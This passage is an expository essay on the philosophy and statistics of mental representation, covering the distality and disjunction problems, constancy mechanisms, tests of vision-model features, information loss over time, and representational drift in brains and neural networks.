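The statistical connection between a state and its causes usually gets weaker with each step back along the chain. Choosing the cause with the strongest connection would therefore usually select the nearest one, which is a problem if the state stands for something further back.

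Let D stand for the presence of a dog, R for the retinal state and B for the belief. If the dog affects the belief only through the retinal state, then R screens off D from B, which means that

P(B | R and D) = P(B | R), and
P(B | not-R and D) = P(B | not-R).

Once we know whether the retinal state occurred, learning that there was a dog doesn't change the probability of the belief.

When there is a dog, the retinal state either occurs or does not. If we add up the two cases, and use the equations above to drop D where it makes no difference, we get

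P(B | D) = P(R | D) × P(B | R) + P(not-R | D) × P(B | not-R).

The probability of the belief given a dog is therefore a weighted average of its probabilities with and without the retinal state. If the retinal state makes the belief more likely, this average is below P(B | R) unless the dog produces the retinal state every time. Suppose the dog produces the retinal state with probability 0.9, and the belief has probability 0.95 given the retinal state and 0.01 without it. Then the probability of the belief given the dog is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.856, which is less than 0.95.

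To compare other measures, we also need to know how common dogs are. Suppose a dog is in view 20% of the time, and the retinal state occurs 5% of the time when no dog is in view.

| Measure | Dog | Retinal state |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the belief, given the cause | 0.856 | 0.950 |
| How much the cause raises the probability of the belief | 0.639 | 0.733 |
| Probability of the cause, given the belief | 0.790 | 0.964 |
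| How much the belief raises the probability of the cause | 0.590 | 0.744 |
| Correlation with the belief | 0.776 | 0.945 |
| Mutual information with the belief | 0.383 bits | 0.628 bits |

The retinal state does better on all six. Different numbers could reverse the third row, but not the others, as long as each cause makes the next more likely and screens off the ones before it. The reason is clearest for correlation, because for yes-or-no events like these, the correlation between the two ends of the chain is the product of the correlations at each link, here 0.821 × 0.945 = 0.776. For mutual information, the data processing inequality implies that the belief can't carry more information about the dog than about the retinal state.

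Neural networks are an extreme case. Most vision models compute each layer from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so the exact pixels completely determine a late feature's activation, and knowing more about the dog can't help predict it once the pixels are known.

### Roche and Sober's result

Roche and Sober wanted to know whether any theory could solve both problems using only a list of possible causes and their probabilities. They set two tests, and made both easy to pass:

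- **Disjunction.** Dogs and foxes both sometimes occur with the belief. There must be at least one possible set of probabilities for which the theory implies that the belief represents dogs, and not foxes or "dog or fox".
- **Distality.** Each cause in a chain raises the probability of everything after it, and each link screens off the links before it. There must be at least one set of probabilities for which the theory implies that the belief represents the dog, and not the retinal state or some cause of the dog's presence.

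They call passing both tests "the hard problem". They began with eight theories, but two turned out to be equivalent, because if X raises the probability of B, then B raises the probability of X.

| The belief B represents a cause X if and only if... | Disjunction | Distality |
|---|---|---|
| X is certain given B | Fails | Fails |
| B is certain given X | Passes | Fails |
| X and B raise each other's probability (two equivalent theories) | Passes | Fails |
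| X is more probable given B than any other candidate | Fails | Passes |
| B is more probable given X than given any other candidate | Passes | Fails |
| B raises the probability of X more than that of any other candidate | Passes | Fails |
| X raises the probability of B more than any other candidate does | Passes | Fails |

None of the theories passes both tests. The theory that a belief stands for the cause most probable given that belief fails on disjunction because "dog or fox" can never be less probable than "dog". Most of the others fail on distality because the retinal state scores higher than the dog on the measure they use. The theory that only requires X and B to raise each other's probability fails because the dog, the retinal state and the earlier cause all meet that condition, so it does not single out any one of them.

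Roche and Sober then combined the theories in every possible way, producing 120 hybrids that join conditions with "and" and 120 that join them with "or". None of these passes both tests either. Every "and" hybrid excludes the dog in one of the tests because at least one of its conditions does. An "or" hybrid admits the retinal state, or "dog or fox", if any of its parts does. Theories that give only a necessary condition for content, or only a sufficient one, do no better.

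Even the passes in the table are only weak support for a theory. The most-probable-cause theory passes on distality in an example where the retinal state never occurs without the dog, but the dog often occurs without the retinal state. The dog therefore can't be less probable than the retinal state, whatever the belief is about. In the example for disjunction, the belief occurs in more than 99% of the cases where neither animal is present, which would be odd for a belief about dogs. Roche and Sober accept that such examples may be unrealistic. They regard a failure as fatal to a theory, but a pass as only a minor point in its favor.

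They also considered three ways to rescue the approach. One was to weaken the theories, as above. Another was to use correlation or mutual information. A theory that chooses the cause with the highest correlation solves the disjunction problem but not the distality problem. Their mutual information theory first selects the question that the belief is most informative about, such as whether there is a dog or whether the retinal state occurred, and then selects an answer. It fails at the first step because the belief is at least as informative about the retinal state as about the dog.

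They found more promise in other measures of how strongly the belief supports each candidate. One such measure is

P(X | B)² − P(X)².

A theory that chooses the candidate with the highest value passes both tests. In the distality example, the dog scores 0.393 and the retinal state 0.377. But Roche and Sober admit that they have no reason to square the probabilities rather than cube them. The theory also fails a stricter version of the disjunction test, in which dogs and foxes each raise the probability of the belief, as they usually do when we mistake one for the other. With the numbers from the earlier table, it would choose the retinal state by 0.88 to 0.58. Still, its success on the two original tests shows that no general proof rules out every theory of this kind.

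The result also doesn't cover theories that use facts beyond probabilities and causes, such as what a state was selected to do. The result is only about what gives a state its content, so a researcher can still use statistics to narrow down the candidates.

Finally, the distality test assumes that the dog's whole effect on the belief passes through one retinal state. Suppose instead that the retinal state in the table is two patterns, one for dogs facing left and one for dogs facing right, which are equally common and never occur together. Neither pattern now screens off the dog, because a dog can cause the belief through the other one. The dog correlates with the belief more strongly (0.776) than either pattern does (0.626), but less strongly than the disjunction "one pattern or the other" (0.945). Disjunctions of proximal causes are also the main difficulty for the constancy proposal discussed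 below.

### Faces and earlier brain activity

The distality problem affects how neuroscientists assign contents in practice. They usually take the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain, to represent faces. Suppose a group of cells there fires strongly when someone sees a face, and that when the group fires, a face is the thing most likely to be present. On several recent theories, a state represents whatever has the highest statistical dependence with it, so this might seem enough to show that the firing represents a face.

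Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, point out that some cells in the thalamus, an earlier stage of visual processing, are also active whenever there is a face. They say the face area will normally depend more strongly on those cells than on faces. Informational theories would then imply that the face area represents activity in the thalamus. Roche and Sober note that Artiga and Sebastián only assert this statistical claim, and offer a proof that they say supports it.

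The philosopher Chris Eliasmith, who holds one of these theories, tried to exclude such contents by a rule. A state can't represent anything connected to it by a computation inside the system. Artiga and Sebastián have three objections:

- Many people define a computation as a process that operates on representations, so we would need to know which states are representations before we could apply the rule.
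- The rule does not exclude causes outside the brain, such as light or "face-looking things".
- Some brain states really do represent other states of the brain or body, and the rule would exclude those contents too.

Researchers who label features in networks follow a similar rule without stating it. A labelling model works only from passages or pictures, so it never suggests that a feature represents "units 14 and 90 in layer 3 are active". This may be a sensible convention for labels, but it isn't a discovery about the feature. It also leaves "dog" and "dog-looking pattern of pixels" as equally good labels.

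Artiga and Sebastián also question whether a state must have its strongest connection with what it represents. Droneflies are harmless but look like honeybees, so predators avoid both. Suppose either insect activates a predator's "bee" state 60% of the time, and that 40% of the insects it meets are bees and 60% are droneflies. Most activations then come from droneflies. But the state must mean something like "bee" or "dangerous", or we couldn't explain why the predator avoids a harmless meal. If content depended on which cause was most common, killing some bees could change what the state represents.

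One proposal is that content depends on a state's function, roughly what it is for. A state could have the function of responding to faces even if it correlates better with activity in the thalamus. As its proponents admit, this proposal creates a problem for informational theories, since the statistics would then do little to explain content.

### Constancy mechanisms

A state's function doesn't by itself determine which link of the causal chain the state stands for, because a visual system responds to objects by responding to light. If evolution selected a toad's visual system for responding to worms, it also selected that system for responding to the retinal images that worms produce.

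The philosopher Karen Neander tried to use this order of means and ends. According to Martinez's review of her book *A Mark of the Mental*, she held that a state represents C and not Q if its function is to respond to C by responding to Q, but not the reverse. The toad responds to worms by responding to light, not the other way around. Martinez doubts that this works if we judge the toad's cells by what they can discriminate, because they carry at least as much information about the light as about the worm.

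Neander's principle can also pick a cause too far back in the chain. In a hypothetical case, an insect turns red when it eats potassium, and a toad has evolved to catch red insects because it needs potassium. The toad responds to potassium by responding to red, so the principle implies that its visual state represents potassium. Neander did not want this result because she held that such states represent visible properties.

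*Perceiving the World Outside* (Schulte, 2018) proposed a different solution, based on constancy mechanisms. A constancy mechanism keeps a perceptual state the same when the object stays the same but the stimulation changes. For example, a sheet of white paper looks white both in sunlight and in a dim room, although it reflects far more light in the sun.

Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, quotes Schulte's main example, prey-detecting cells in the toad's brain. These cells respond to an elongated object 1 cm high both when it is far away and its retinal image is 2° high, and when it is very close and the image is 32° high. The object is present every time the cells fire normally, while the retinal pattern varies, so Schulte concludes that the cells represent the object.

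The retinal patterns together form a disjunction ("this pattern, or that one, or..."), which is also present every time. To exclude it, Schulte adds the condition that a state represents its most natural cause, meaning the least disjunctive one. If several causes tie as most natural, the state represents the most immediate of them. The toad's state therefore represents a red speck, not the potassium behind it.

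### Objections to the constancy proposal

Garson argues in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* that Dretske had already found a better solution in 1986. A kangaroo rat might detect a rattlesnake by its appearance or by its sound, and either is enough to activate the same state. It would be arbitrary to say the state represents the sight and not the sound, so we should say it represents the snake. Constancy mechanisms are one way to map many stimuli onto one state, but they usually work within a single sense. Garson thinks Schulte's argument supports Dretske's more general idea equally well and gives no reason to restrict it to constancy.

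Garson also objects that the naturalness condition is ad hoc, because it serves only to exclude a content that Schulte doesn't want. Dretske dealt with disjunctions by pointing out that some animals can learn new signs. The rat may learn to recognise the snake by smell too, so no fixed list of stimuli describes what activates the state over the rat's lifetime. The snake is common to all the signs, including those the rat hasn't learned yet.

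This reply works less well for a trained network. Its weights no longer change, so the images that activate a feature form a fixed disjunction, which is enormous but finite. Dretske's point could apply during training, when a feature can acquire new triggers, or to a model that its developers continue to train.

Garson argues that the potassium example has nothing to do with distality. Everyone agrees that the toad's state is about the insect, and the dispute is about which of the insect's properties it represents. Feature labels can be ambiguous in the same way. A researcher may be sure that a feature is about the animal in a photograph, and not the pixels, without knowing whether it represents "dog", "pet" or "furry". In *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* (2022), Schulte replied that Garson's criticisms are mistaken and argued against the Dretskean alternative.

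Balthazar's objection is more serious for anyone testing for constancy, because it concerns how the mechanisms work. A visual system receives only light, so it can keep its state stable only by responding to something in the light that is also stable. Balthazar gives the example of a simple mechanism that treats the brightest region in view as white.

Suppose a white surface reflects all the light that reaches it, and a grey one next to it reflects half. Under light of intensity 6, they send 6 and 3 units to the eye. Under light of intensity 3, they send 3 and 1.5. The white surface is the brighter of the two both times, so the mechanism correctly produces the "white" state for it. But if light of intensity 3 falls on the white surface and light of intensity 9 falls on the grey one, they send 3 and 4.5 units, and the mechanism wrongly produces the "white" state for the grey one.

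When the mechanism works, the "white" state always occurs with both a white surface and a brightest region in the incoming light. Constancy rules out any particular amount of light as the state's content, but it doesn't rule out the brightest region. Schulte's naturalness condition doesn't clearly rule it out either. "Brightest region" is a relation between parts of the image, not a long disjunction, and Balthazar argues that the physical properties that give surfaces their colours are just as relational.

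Balthazar also points out that constancy helps only if conditions varied while the state was acquiring its function. If a species always lived under the same light, white surfaces always produced the same pattern of light. Its visual system might cope with other lighting, but that ability would have played no part in the system's selection. The same would be true of a vision model trained only on studio photographs.

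Schulte's proposal therefore only narrows the choice. When a state stays stable across changes in stimulation, we can rule out simple proximal contents such as a level of brightness or the size of an image, but the state may still stand for some more complex pattern in the image. This is particularly hard to rule out in a vision model, because all its features are functions of the pixels.

### Testing a vision model

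A researcher can still turn the proposal into a useful experiment on a feature labelled "dog". They first change the pixels while keeping the object fixed, then change the object while keeping the pixels nearly fixed.

For the first part, the researcher needs images of the same dogs under different lighting, from different angles and at different sizes, along with matching images of other objects. Without the other objects, a feature that was always active would seem perfectly constant. Computer-generated scenes allow the most control. Image generators are another option. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) describes a dataset of 33 object classes, with variants made by one model that replaces the background and another that generates new viewpoints. With generated images, the researcher has to check that the object hasn't changed.

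The researcher then measures how much of the variation in the feature's activation comes from the object and how much from the conditions. Suppose half the images show dogs, and the activation averages 8 for dogs and 1 for everything else, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. Each group's average is 3.5 from the overall average, so the difference between the groups contributes a variance of 3.5² = 12.25, and the variation within them contributes 1. The presence of a dog therefore accounts for 12.25/13.25, or 92%, of the total variance. Doing the same for units in an early layer gives a baseline.

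The second part needs pairs of images that are almost the same but show different things, such as a dog and a lifelike toy in the same pose. The images must differ in some pixels, because identical images would produce the same activation. For a feature labelled "white surface", the researcher can keep one patch of pixels identical and change only its surroundings, so that the patch shows a white wall in shadow in one image and a grey wall in sunlight in the other.

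| Same object, different pixels | Similar pixels, different object | Reading this supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation is stable | Activation changes | The feature tracks the object | Whether it represents dogs or a complex pattern that only dogs produce |
| Activation is stable | Activation is stable | The feature tracks an appearance that dogs and toys share | Whether it represents that appearance, or represents dogs and mistakes the toy for one |
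| Activation changes | Activation is stable | The feature tracks something simpler in the image, such as brightness or a texture | Whether several features together track the object |
| Activation changes | Activation changes | The feature depends on both the object and the conditions | Whether it represents something like "dog seen from the side" or has no clear content |

The best evidence that the feature represents dogs would be an activation that stays stable for the same dog and changes a lot for the toy. This would show that the feature doesn't depend on any one level of brightness, size or outline, and that it responds to small differences in the image when they distinguish dogs from toys. The feature could still represent a complicated pixel pattern that dogs produce and toys don't.

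If the feature is equally active for the toy, the experiment can't show whether that activity is an error, which is the disjunction problem again. An unstable feature may still represent a fact about the world rather than pixels, such as that a dog is seen from the side, which changes when the camera moves.

The researcher can learn more by finding what keeps a feature stable. In *Deep Neural Models for color discrimination and color constancy*, Flachot and Akbarinia (2020) trained networks to identify the surface colour of objects in computer-generated scenes, using 2,115 shapes, 1,600 standard colours and 278 kinds of natural lighting. A network trained under varying light achieved high colour constancy, and did best when the lighting varied as daylight does. But its constancy decreased as they removed cues from the scene. The network seems to have relied on relations between an object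 and its surroundings, much as in Balthazar's example. If a "white surface" feature loses its stability when the surroundings disappear, the researcher learns which proximal contents are still candidates, although this doesn't prove that the feature represents those relations.

Results from one model may not hold for another. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) compared how well the features of several vision models could be used to identify an object's parts from new viewpoints, a task none of the models had been explicitly trained for. The DINO family, which learns from images without labels, did best. CLIP, which learns to match images with text, generally came next, and SigLIP2 did much worse. The comparison evaluated each model's features as a whole, not individually.

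A researcher also can't infer constancy inside a model from its answers, because a model could answer correctly by combining many features that are individually unstable. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked 155 models questions about images and videos in which an object's colour, size or shape stayed the same but its appearance changed. The average accuracy of these models, which are now old, was 72% for shape, 59% for colour and 58% for size.

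Sun and colleagues ask whether such models have "functional" constancy, a real ability to compensate for changes in conditions, or only "correlational" constancy, which arises because their training data happened to cover those conditions. A researcher would distinguish the two by testing the models with lighting and angles missing from the training data. But on Schulte's theory, as Balthazar interprets it, only conditions that varied during training can help give a feature distal content. The researcher therefore needs to know which conditions the training data covered, and should report results for familiar and unfamiliar conditions separately.

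If a feature fails the test, the researcher should test groups of features before concluding that the network represents only patterns in the image. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that individual features can differ between separately trained sparse autoencoders even when the subspaces they occupy are much the same. Likewise, what stays constant when the lighting changes may be a pattern across several features, which a test of one feature at a time would miss.

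## Allowing for information lost over time

Each link in a causal chain can lose information, which is why the belief in the last section was more weakly connected with the dog than with the retinal state. In the same way, a state can lose information about its cause as time passes. Stumps rot, new memories interfere with old ones, and further training changes a network's features. Anyone who infers a past cause from a present state needs to know how much information about that cause could have survived.

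### Two theorems about past and present

Sober and Steel (2013), in *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes*, approach this question through two theorems about mutual information.

The data processing inequality applies when a distal cause D affects a proximal cause P, which in turn affects E. If P screens off D from E, then

I(E; D) ≤ I(E; P) and I(E; D) ≤ I(P; D).

E can't carry more information about D than it carries about P, or than P carries about D. If Ann tells Bob a story and Bob tells Carol, Carol can't know more about Ann's version than Bob does unless she has another source. This holds even if the links work in different ways. One could be light travelling to a camera, and the next a computation in a network.

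The Markov chain convergence theorem is about the long run. It applies to a system that moves step by step among a fixed number of states, under four conditions:

- The probability of moving from one state to another never changes.
- The system can eventually get from any state to any other.
- It doesn't go through its states in a fixed cycle. (It is enough that it can always stay in its current state for another step.)
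- Its next state depends only on its current state, and not on how it got there.

In any such system, the mutual information between past and present approaches zero exponentially fast as the time between them grows. It never increases along the way, because of the data processing inequality.

Both theorems are pure mathematics, but whether a particular brain or network meets their conditions is an empirical question. A clock hand that moves forward one hour every hour breaks the third condition. If it points to five now and we know 100 hours have passed, we can work out that it started at one.

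### A worked example

Suppose a switch is equally likely to start on or off, and has a 5% chance of flipping at each step. The probability that it was in its present state n steps ago is

(1 + 0.9ⁿ) / 2,

where 0.9 is 1 minus twice the chance of a flip. If we call this probability p, the mutual information between the two states is

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

| Steps back | Probability that the state was the same | Mutual information |
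|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.71 bits |
| 2 | 90.5% | 0.55 bits |
| 5 | 79.5% | 0.27 bits |
| 10 | 67.4% | 0.09 bits |
| 20 | 56.1% | 0.01 bits |
| 50 | 50.3% | 0.00002 bits |

Someone who sees that the switch is on and guesses that it was on ten steps ago will be right about two-thirds of the time. At fifty steps, the guess is about as accurate as a coin toss, and examining the switch more carefully wouldn't help. This calculation assumes that we know the flip rate, which we often don't.

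### Favouring a cause and making it probable

Someone who ignores how common each cause was to begin with can draw the wrong conclusion even from a present state that carries plenty of information. In Sober and Steel's example, a system is in state 0 or state 1. The probability that it is in state 0 now is 0.96 if it was in state 0 in the past, but only 0.02 if it was in state 1. Finding it in state 0 now therefore favours a past state of 0 by a ratio of 0.96/0.02 = 48. Sober and Steel follow the statistician Richard Royall in counting any ratio of 8 or more as strong evidence.

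However, a past state of 0 may still be improbable. Suppose that only 1% of such systems started in state 0, so the odds were 1 to 99. The observation multiplies these odds by 48, giving 48 to 99, or a probability of about 33%. State 0 is now far more likely than before, but state 1 is still about twice as likely as state 0.

The same is true of feature labels. If a feature is active on 96% of photographs of badgers and 2% of all others, an activation is strong evidence of a badger. But if only 1% of the photographs show badgers, about two-thirds of the activations occur on photographs without badgers.

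The likelihood ratio also shrinks with time. For the switch, it is 19 one step back, 9.5 two steps back, 6.4 three steps back and 2.1 ten steps back. By Royall's convention, the present state is strong evidence about only the last two steps.

### Which processes erase the past fastest

Sober and Steel asked how the kind of evolution a population goes through affects what we can learn about its past. They used a standard model from population genetics, in which the population has a fixed size and each individual has trait A or trait B. At each step, one individual produces a copy of itself and one dies.

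Suppose that everyone in a population of 20 now has trait A. How strongly does this favour the hypothesis that ten individuals once had it over the hypothesis that five did? If there is no mutation and one trait has had time to take over completely, the answer under pure chance, or drift, is 10/5 = 2. If one trait has a constant advantage, it is

(1 − c¹⁰) / (1 − c⁵),

where c is the fitness of B divided by the fitness of A. Their formulas give these ratios for the five processes they compare, with an advantage of 25% in the two cases of constant selection:

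| Process | Likelihood ratio, ten against five |
|---|---|
| Selection for whichever trait is more common | 52 |
| Constant selection against A | 4.1 |
| Drift | 2 |
| Constant selection for A | 1.3 |
| Selection for whichever trait is rarer | 1.0002 |

Constant selection for A erases more information than drift because A would probably have taken over from either starting point. Constant selection against A preserves more than drift, because if A took over despite a disadvantage, it probably started from the larger number. Selection for the more common trait preserves even more with these numbers, since it amplifies the initial difference. Other numbers can change the order of the top two rows, but drift always ranks between them and the other two, provided the smaller starting number is under half the population. The same order holds with a little mutation and a long but finite time.

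Darwin had similarly noticed that shared traits are better evidence of common ancestry when they are useless or harmful. Whales and fish both have fins, but this is weak evidence that they share an ancestor, because fins are useful to anything that swims.

Information about the past eventually disappears in all five processes when there is mutation, because the convergence theorem then applies. Without mutation, the population gets stuck with one trait, so some of that information lasts forever.

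Branching can offset the loss. If an ancient ancestor has a hundred living descendants and a more recent one has only two, we may learn more about the ancient one. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the recent ancestor screens off only its own two descendants from the ancient one. In the switch example, one descendant ten steps later matches its ancestor 67% of the time. With 101 such descendants that changed independently, the majority would match more than 99.9% of the time. Descendants that share part of their history usually provide less information, though Sober and Steel mention exceptions when there are five or more states.

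### An analogy with training

Training is a little like selection, since it keeps changes that reduce the error. By analogy, we might expect to learn less from a strongly optimised feature about its particular origins. An edge detector is useful for almost any collection of photographs, so a researcher who finds one learns little about which photographs the network was trained on. A feature that responds to one photo agency's watermark would be much more informative, because it would be hard to explain without that watermark in the training data.

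This is only an analogy, and Sober and Steel's results don't carry over to gradient descent, which adjusts a single network, whereas selection acts on a population. Their results also show that the kind of selection matters. Selection for the more common trait preserves information about a population's starting state. Similarly, training will preserve information about the starting weights if a unit that happens to respond slightly to dogs at the start gets most of the later updates for dogs.

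A strongly optimised feature can still be good evidence of what training rewarded. Similarly, fins are weak evidence of an animal's ancestry but good evidence that its ancestors lived in water. A researcher could test the analogy by training networks on different collections of photographs and checking whether the features that reduce error most are the ones that appear in every network.

### Loss across layers and long texts

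A network can lose information even though each layer follows a fixed rule. Sober and Steel point out that in a deterministic system we can recover the exact past only if no two past states lead to the same present one. Many networks replace negative numbers with zero, so −3 and −1 both become zero, and nothing computed from that zero alone can distinguish them.

The data processing inequality applies to layers because it allows every link in the chain to be different. The convergence theorem generally doesn't apply, since each layer has its own weights. But the inequality also requires each layer to affect later layers only through the next one, and many networks have connections that skip layers. If a probe does better on a later layer than on an earlier one, this shows only that the later layer has the information about dogs in a form that a simple probe can use, not that it has more of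 it.

How much information a network loses over a long text depends on how it stores earlier words. A recurrent network keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it after each word. Each new summary is computed from only the previous summary and the new word, so information about the first word can only decrease. A summary of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each holds at most 65,536 bits, so 16,384 words would fill it if each word added four bits that the network couldn't predict.

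Transformers, the networks behind most language models, usually keep a separate record for each word and can access any of them directly, so information about the first word doesn't have to pass through all the later ones. This structure is more like branching than a single chain. The information can still be hard to find in the activations at the latest word, which may mix contributions from thousands of earlier words. If the software drops old text to save memory, the only information left from it is what later records contain.

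### Forgetting at the level of features

Later training can also overwrite what a network learned earlier. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, studied how this happens to individual features. They distinguish three kinds of change:

- **Fading.** The network represents the feature more weakly.
- **Overlap.** The feature's direction turns towards those of other features, which then interfere with it.
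- **Misalignment.** The feature is still there, but later parts of the network no longer read it correctly.

Fading and overlap both reduce what they call a feature's capacity, which measures how cleanly a layer represents it. If φᵢ is the vector for feature i, its capacity is

Cᵢ = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ · φⱼ)²,

where the sum includes the feature itself. For two features of length 1 at an angle of 60°, each has a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. If one fades to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.5 and the other's rises to 0.94. Later layers can't restore lost capacity, but they can learn to correct a misalignment.

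Masip and colleagues trained an image network on five tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell apart two classes of small photographs. They repeated this with four random starting points. They used a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for several versions of a network, to follow features from task to task. They then examined the five most important features for each task.

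Accuracy on each task fell as the network learned new ones, but overlap hardly changed. To test whether misalignment caused the drop in accuracy, the researchers built a new output stage that read the old features in their new positions. This restored accuracy on the first task but barely improved it on the others, so fading was probably the main cause. In two earlier layers, features gained capacity. Overlap was greater when all the tasks shared one output stage, so the cause of forgetting may depend on the setup.

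Masip and colleagues call these results preliminary. They used a small dataset, and a different crosscoder might find different features. Still, fading is a problem for anyone who infers a network's history from its features. If a feature for cats is too weak to detect, the researcher may wrongly conclude that the network never learned about cats.

### Hidden and erased traces

A network that no longer shows a skill may still have the information behind it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained a small language model on English and French, then continued training it on English alone. The model stopped producing French well before the hundredth step of this further training, but its internal representations of French began to deteriorate only after about a hundred steps. Until then, it recovered its French immediately when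 the researchers put French back into the training data.

They found a much larger gap with an artificial grammar. After they removed half of the grammar's rules from the training data, the model soon stopped using those rules. But it could still interpret them in text it was given, and lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

Luo and colleagues attribute the gap to two kinds of change in the weights. The new data pushes some weights steadily in one direction, which quickly changes the output. Random differences between batches also move the weights back and forth, which slowly damages representations that the new data neither uses nor penalises. A hundred equal steps in one direction end 100 steps from the start, but a hundred steps in random directions typically end only about 10 steps away. In line with this explanation, halving the step size doubled the time it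 took to suppress the old output but quadrupled the time it took to lose the representations.

A model can even partly recover information it has forgotten. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on two sets of invented biographies, then fine-tuned it on new people whose details overlapped with only one of the sets. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered and then slowly declined, although the model never saw those biographies again.

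The new data contained no information about the old facts, so by the data processing inequality, the model couldn't have relearned them from it. The information must have been in the weights throughout the collapse. Palit and colleagues found that fine-tuning had shifted the old representations together in one direction, which hid the facts without erasing them. When they subtracted this shift, the collapse disappeared. The later decline was real loss, caused by changes to the representations of individual facts.

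### Representational drift in the brain

Information can also survive while the cells that carry it change. In what neuroscientists call representational drift, the response to a fixed stimulus moves gradually to different cells over days or weeks, without any obvious change in behaviour.

Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, recorded 379 units, which they identified as single neurons, in six mice for 32 days. Every eight days they presented the same four or eight odours, seven times each. Responses on one trial day explained 94% of the variation in responses within that day, 52% eight days later, and 8% after 32 days. Only 2.8% of the units had stable responses.

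The researchers also trained a decoder to identify the odour from activity in the first 0.2 seconds after a sniff. It was right 74% of the time on the first day but only 33% on day 32, when guessing would have given 25%. Decoders trained and tested on the same day did only slightly worse by the end, so the activity still contained information about the odour.

An old decoder fails because it relies on what each cell responded to when the decoder was trained. Suppose cell 1 responds to lemon and cell 2 to mint, and a month later they have swapped. The decoder will output lemon whenever the mouse smells mint, possibly with complete confidence. A researcher who trusted it might conclude that the mouse was misrepresenting mint as lemon, when the mistake is in the decoder. In the study, mice kept fleeing an odour that the researchers had paired with a shock, even though its representation drifted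 about as fast as those of neutral odours.

Representations of odours that the mice smelled every day drifted more slowly. Measured as an angle between patterns of activity, they changed by 0.4° a day, compared with 0.9° for unfamiliar odours. The difference disappeared when the daily exposure stopped.

Some brain areas drift more slowly. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports that in awake mice, decoding accuracy in an earlier stage of the smell system fell from 52% to 33% over four weeks but remained well above chance. Drift also occurs in human vision. *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time* found that, over a year of brain scans, models fitted to one session predicted responses in another less well the further apart the two sessions were.

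### Keeping a decoder up to date

The simplest remedy is to train a new decoder each day, but this requires knowing what the animal was shown. Another is to train one decoder on data from many days. Rule, Loback and colleagues tried this in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (2020), using recordings of mice running through a virtual maze. Within 30 days, 80% of the neurons that had responded strongly to particular locations changed their preferred location. A single decoder trained on all the days did only slightly worse than a separate one for each day, and better than it would have if the drift had been purely random.

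A decoder could also update itself from neural activity alone. In *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, Micou and O'Leary (2026) simulated one that uses changes in which cells fire together to infer how each cell's response has changed. It remained accurate long after a fixed decoder had fallen to chance. It worked better when a few cells changed suddenly than when all of them changed slightly, because small changes are hard to tell from noise. Recordings from two areas of the mouse brain contained such sudden changes.

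This kind of decoder can't always distinguish a change in the code from a change in the world. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* (Yuan, Serences and Aoi, 2026) shows that this matters even when the stimulus seems fixed. The researchers tracked the eyes of 14 people who viewed some of the same images in six sessions over about three weeks. The parts of an image that people looked at differed more between sessions that were further apart. When the researchers dimmed the less-viewed parts of each image and gave the results to a network with fixed weights, its activations changed similarly to drifting brain activity.

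The network's code couldn't have drifted, so the whole change came from the input. This doesn't show that eye movements explain the drift others have measured in brains, and they are unlikely to explain drifting responses to smells. But a researcher should check that the activating cause has stayed the same before concluding that the code has changed.

### Drift inside a language model

A finished network doesn't drift in this way, because its weights are fixed. During training, however, its representations can keep changing after its behaviour has settled. *Not all solutions are created equal (2026)* explains how this can happen in a simple linear network. Many different sets of weights compute the same function, so the weights can change without affecting the network's output. As the representation changes, a decoder fitted to the original one quickly gets worse.

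Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, measured drift in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for programming. For each of 169 elements of the Python language, such as the keyword "for", Wilam tracked which 5% of neurons responded most over two trillion tokens of training. For 16 of these elements, the grammar sometimes determines what comes next. The model's predictions at those points stopped improving within the first 4% of training, but the set of neurons for every element was still changing at the end.

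Only 14% of the neurons in a typical set at the 4% mark were still in it at the end, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Removing the current neurons from the final model worsened its predictions at those points by 0.40 nats (about 0.58 bits) more than removing random ones did. Wilam could not reliably distinguish the effect of removing the old set from that of removing a random set. Many neurons that left a set later returned, but the original set never re-formed.

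These results come from one training run of one model, and the same drift may not occur in sparse autoencoder features, which can span many neurons. But they are a good reason to retest each neuron's label before using it on a later version of a model.

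## Finding out how the medium stores what it records

The last section's calculations about the switch relied on knowing how often it flipped. Someone reading a real trace often doesn't know how the medium changes what it records, and has to work that out as well as the cause.

### A trace with an unknown fading rate

Suppose a trace has a strength of 0.25. It could come from a cause of strength 1 and have faded to a quarter, or from a cause of strength 0.5 and have faded by half. All we know is that

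strength of the trace = strength of the cause × fraction that remains,

which is one equation with two unknowns. Measuring the trace more precisely doesn't help, because every pair of numbers whose product is 0.25 fits it perfectly.

A second trace with a known cause would solve the problem. If a cause of strength 1 left a trace on the same day, and that trace now has a strength of 0.5, then traces from that day have lost half their strength. The first trace now has a strength of 0.25, so its cause had a strength of 0.5. The observer could also wait and measure the first trace again. If it falls to 0.2 in a year, it has kept 80% of its strength over that year, but the observer still has to know the trace's age and assume that it has always faded at this rate to calculate the strength of its cause.

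Some conclusions don't require knowing the fading rate. If two traces of the same age have strengths of 0.25 and 0.125, and both faded at the same rate, the first cause was twice as strong as the second.

### The Darwinian uncertainty principle

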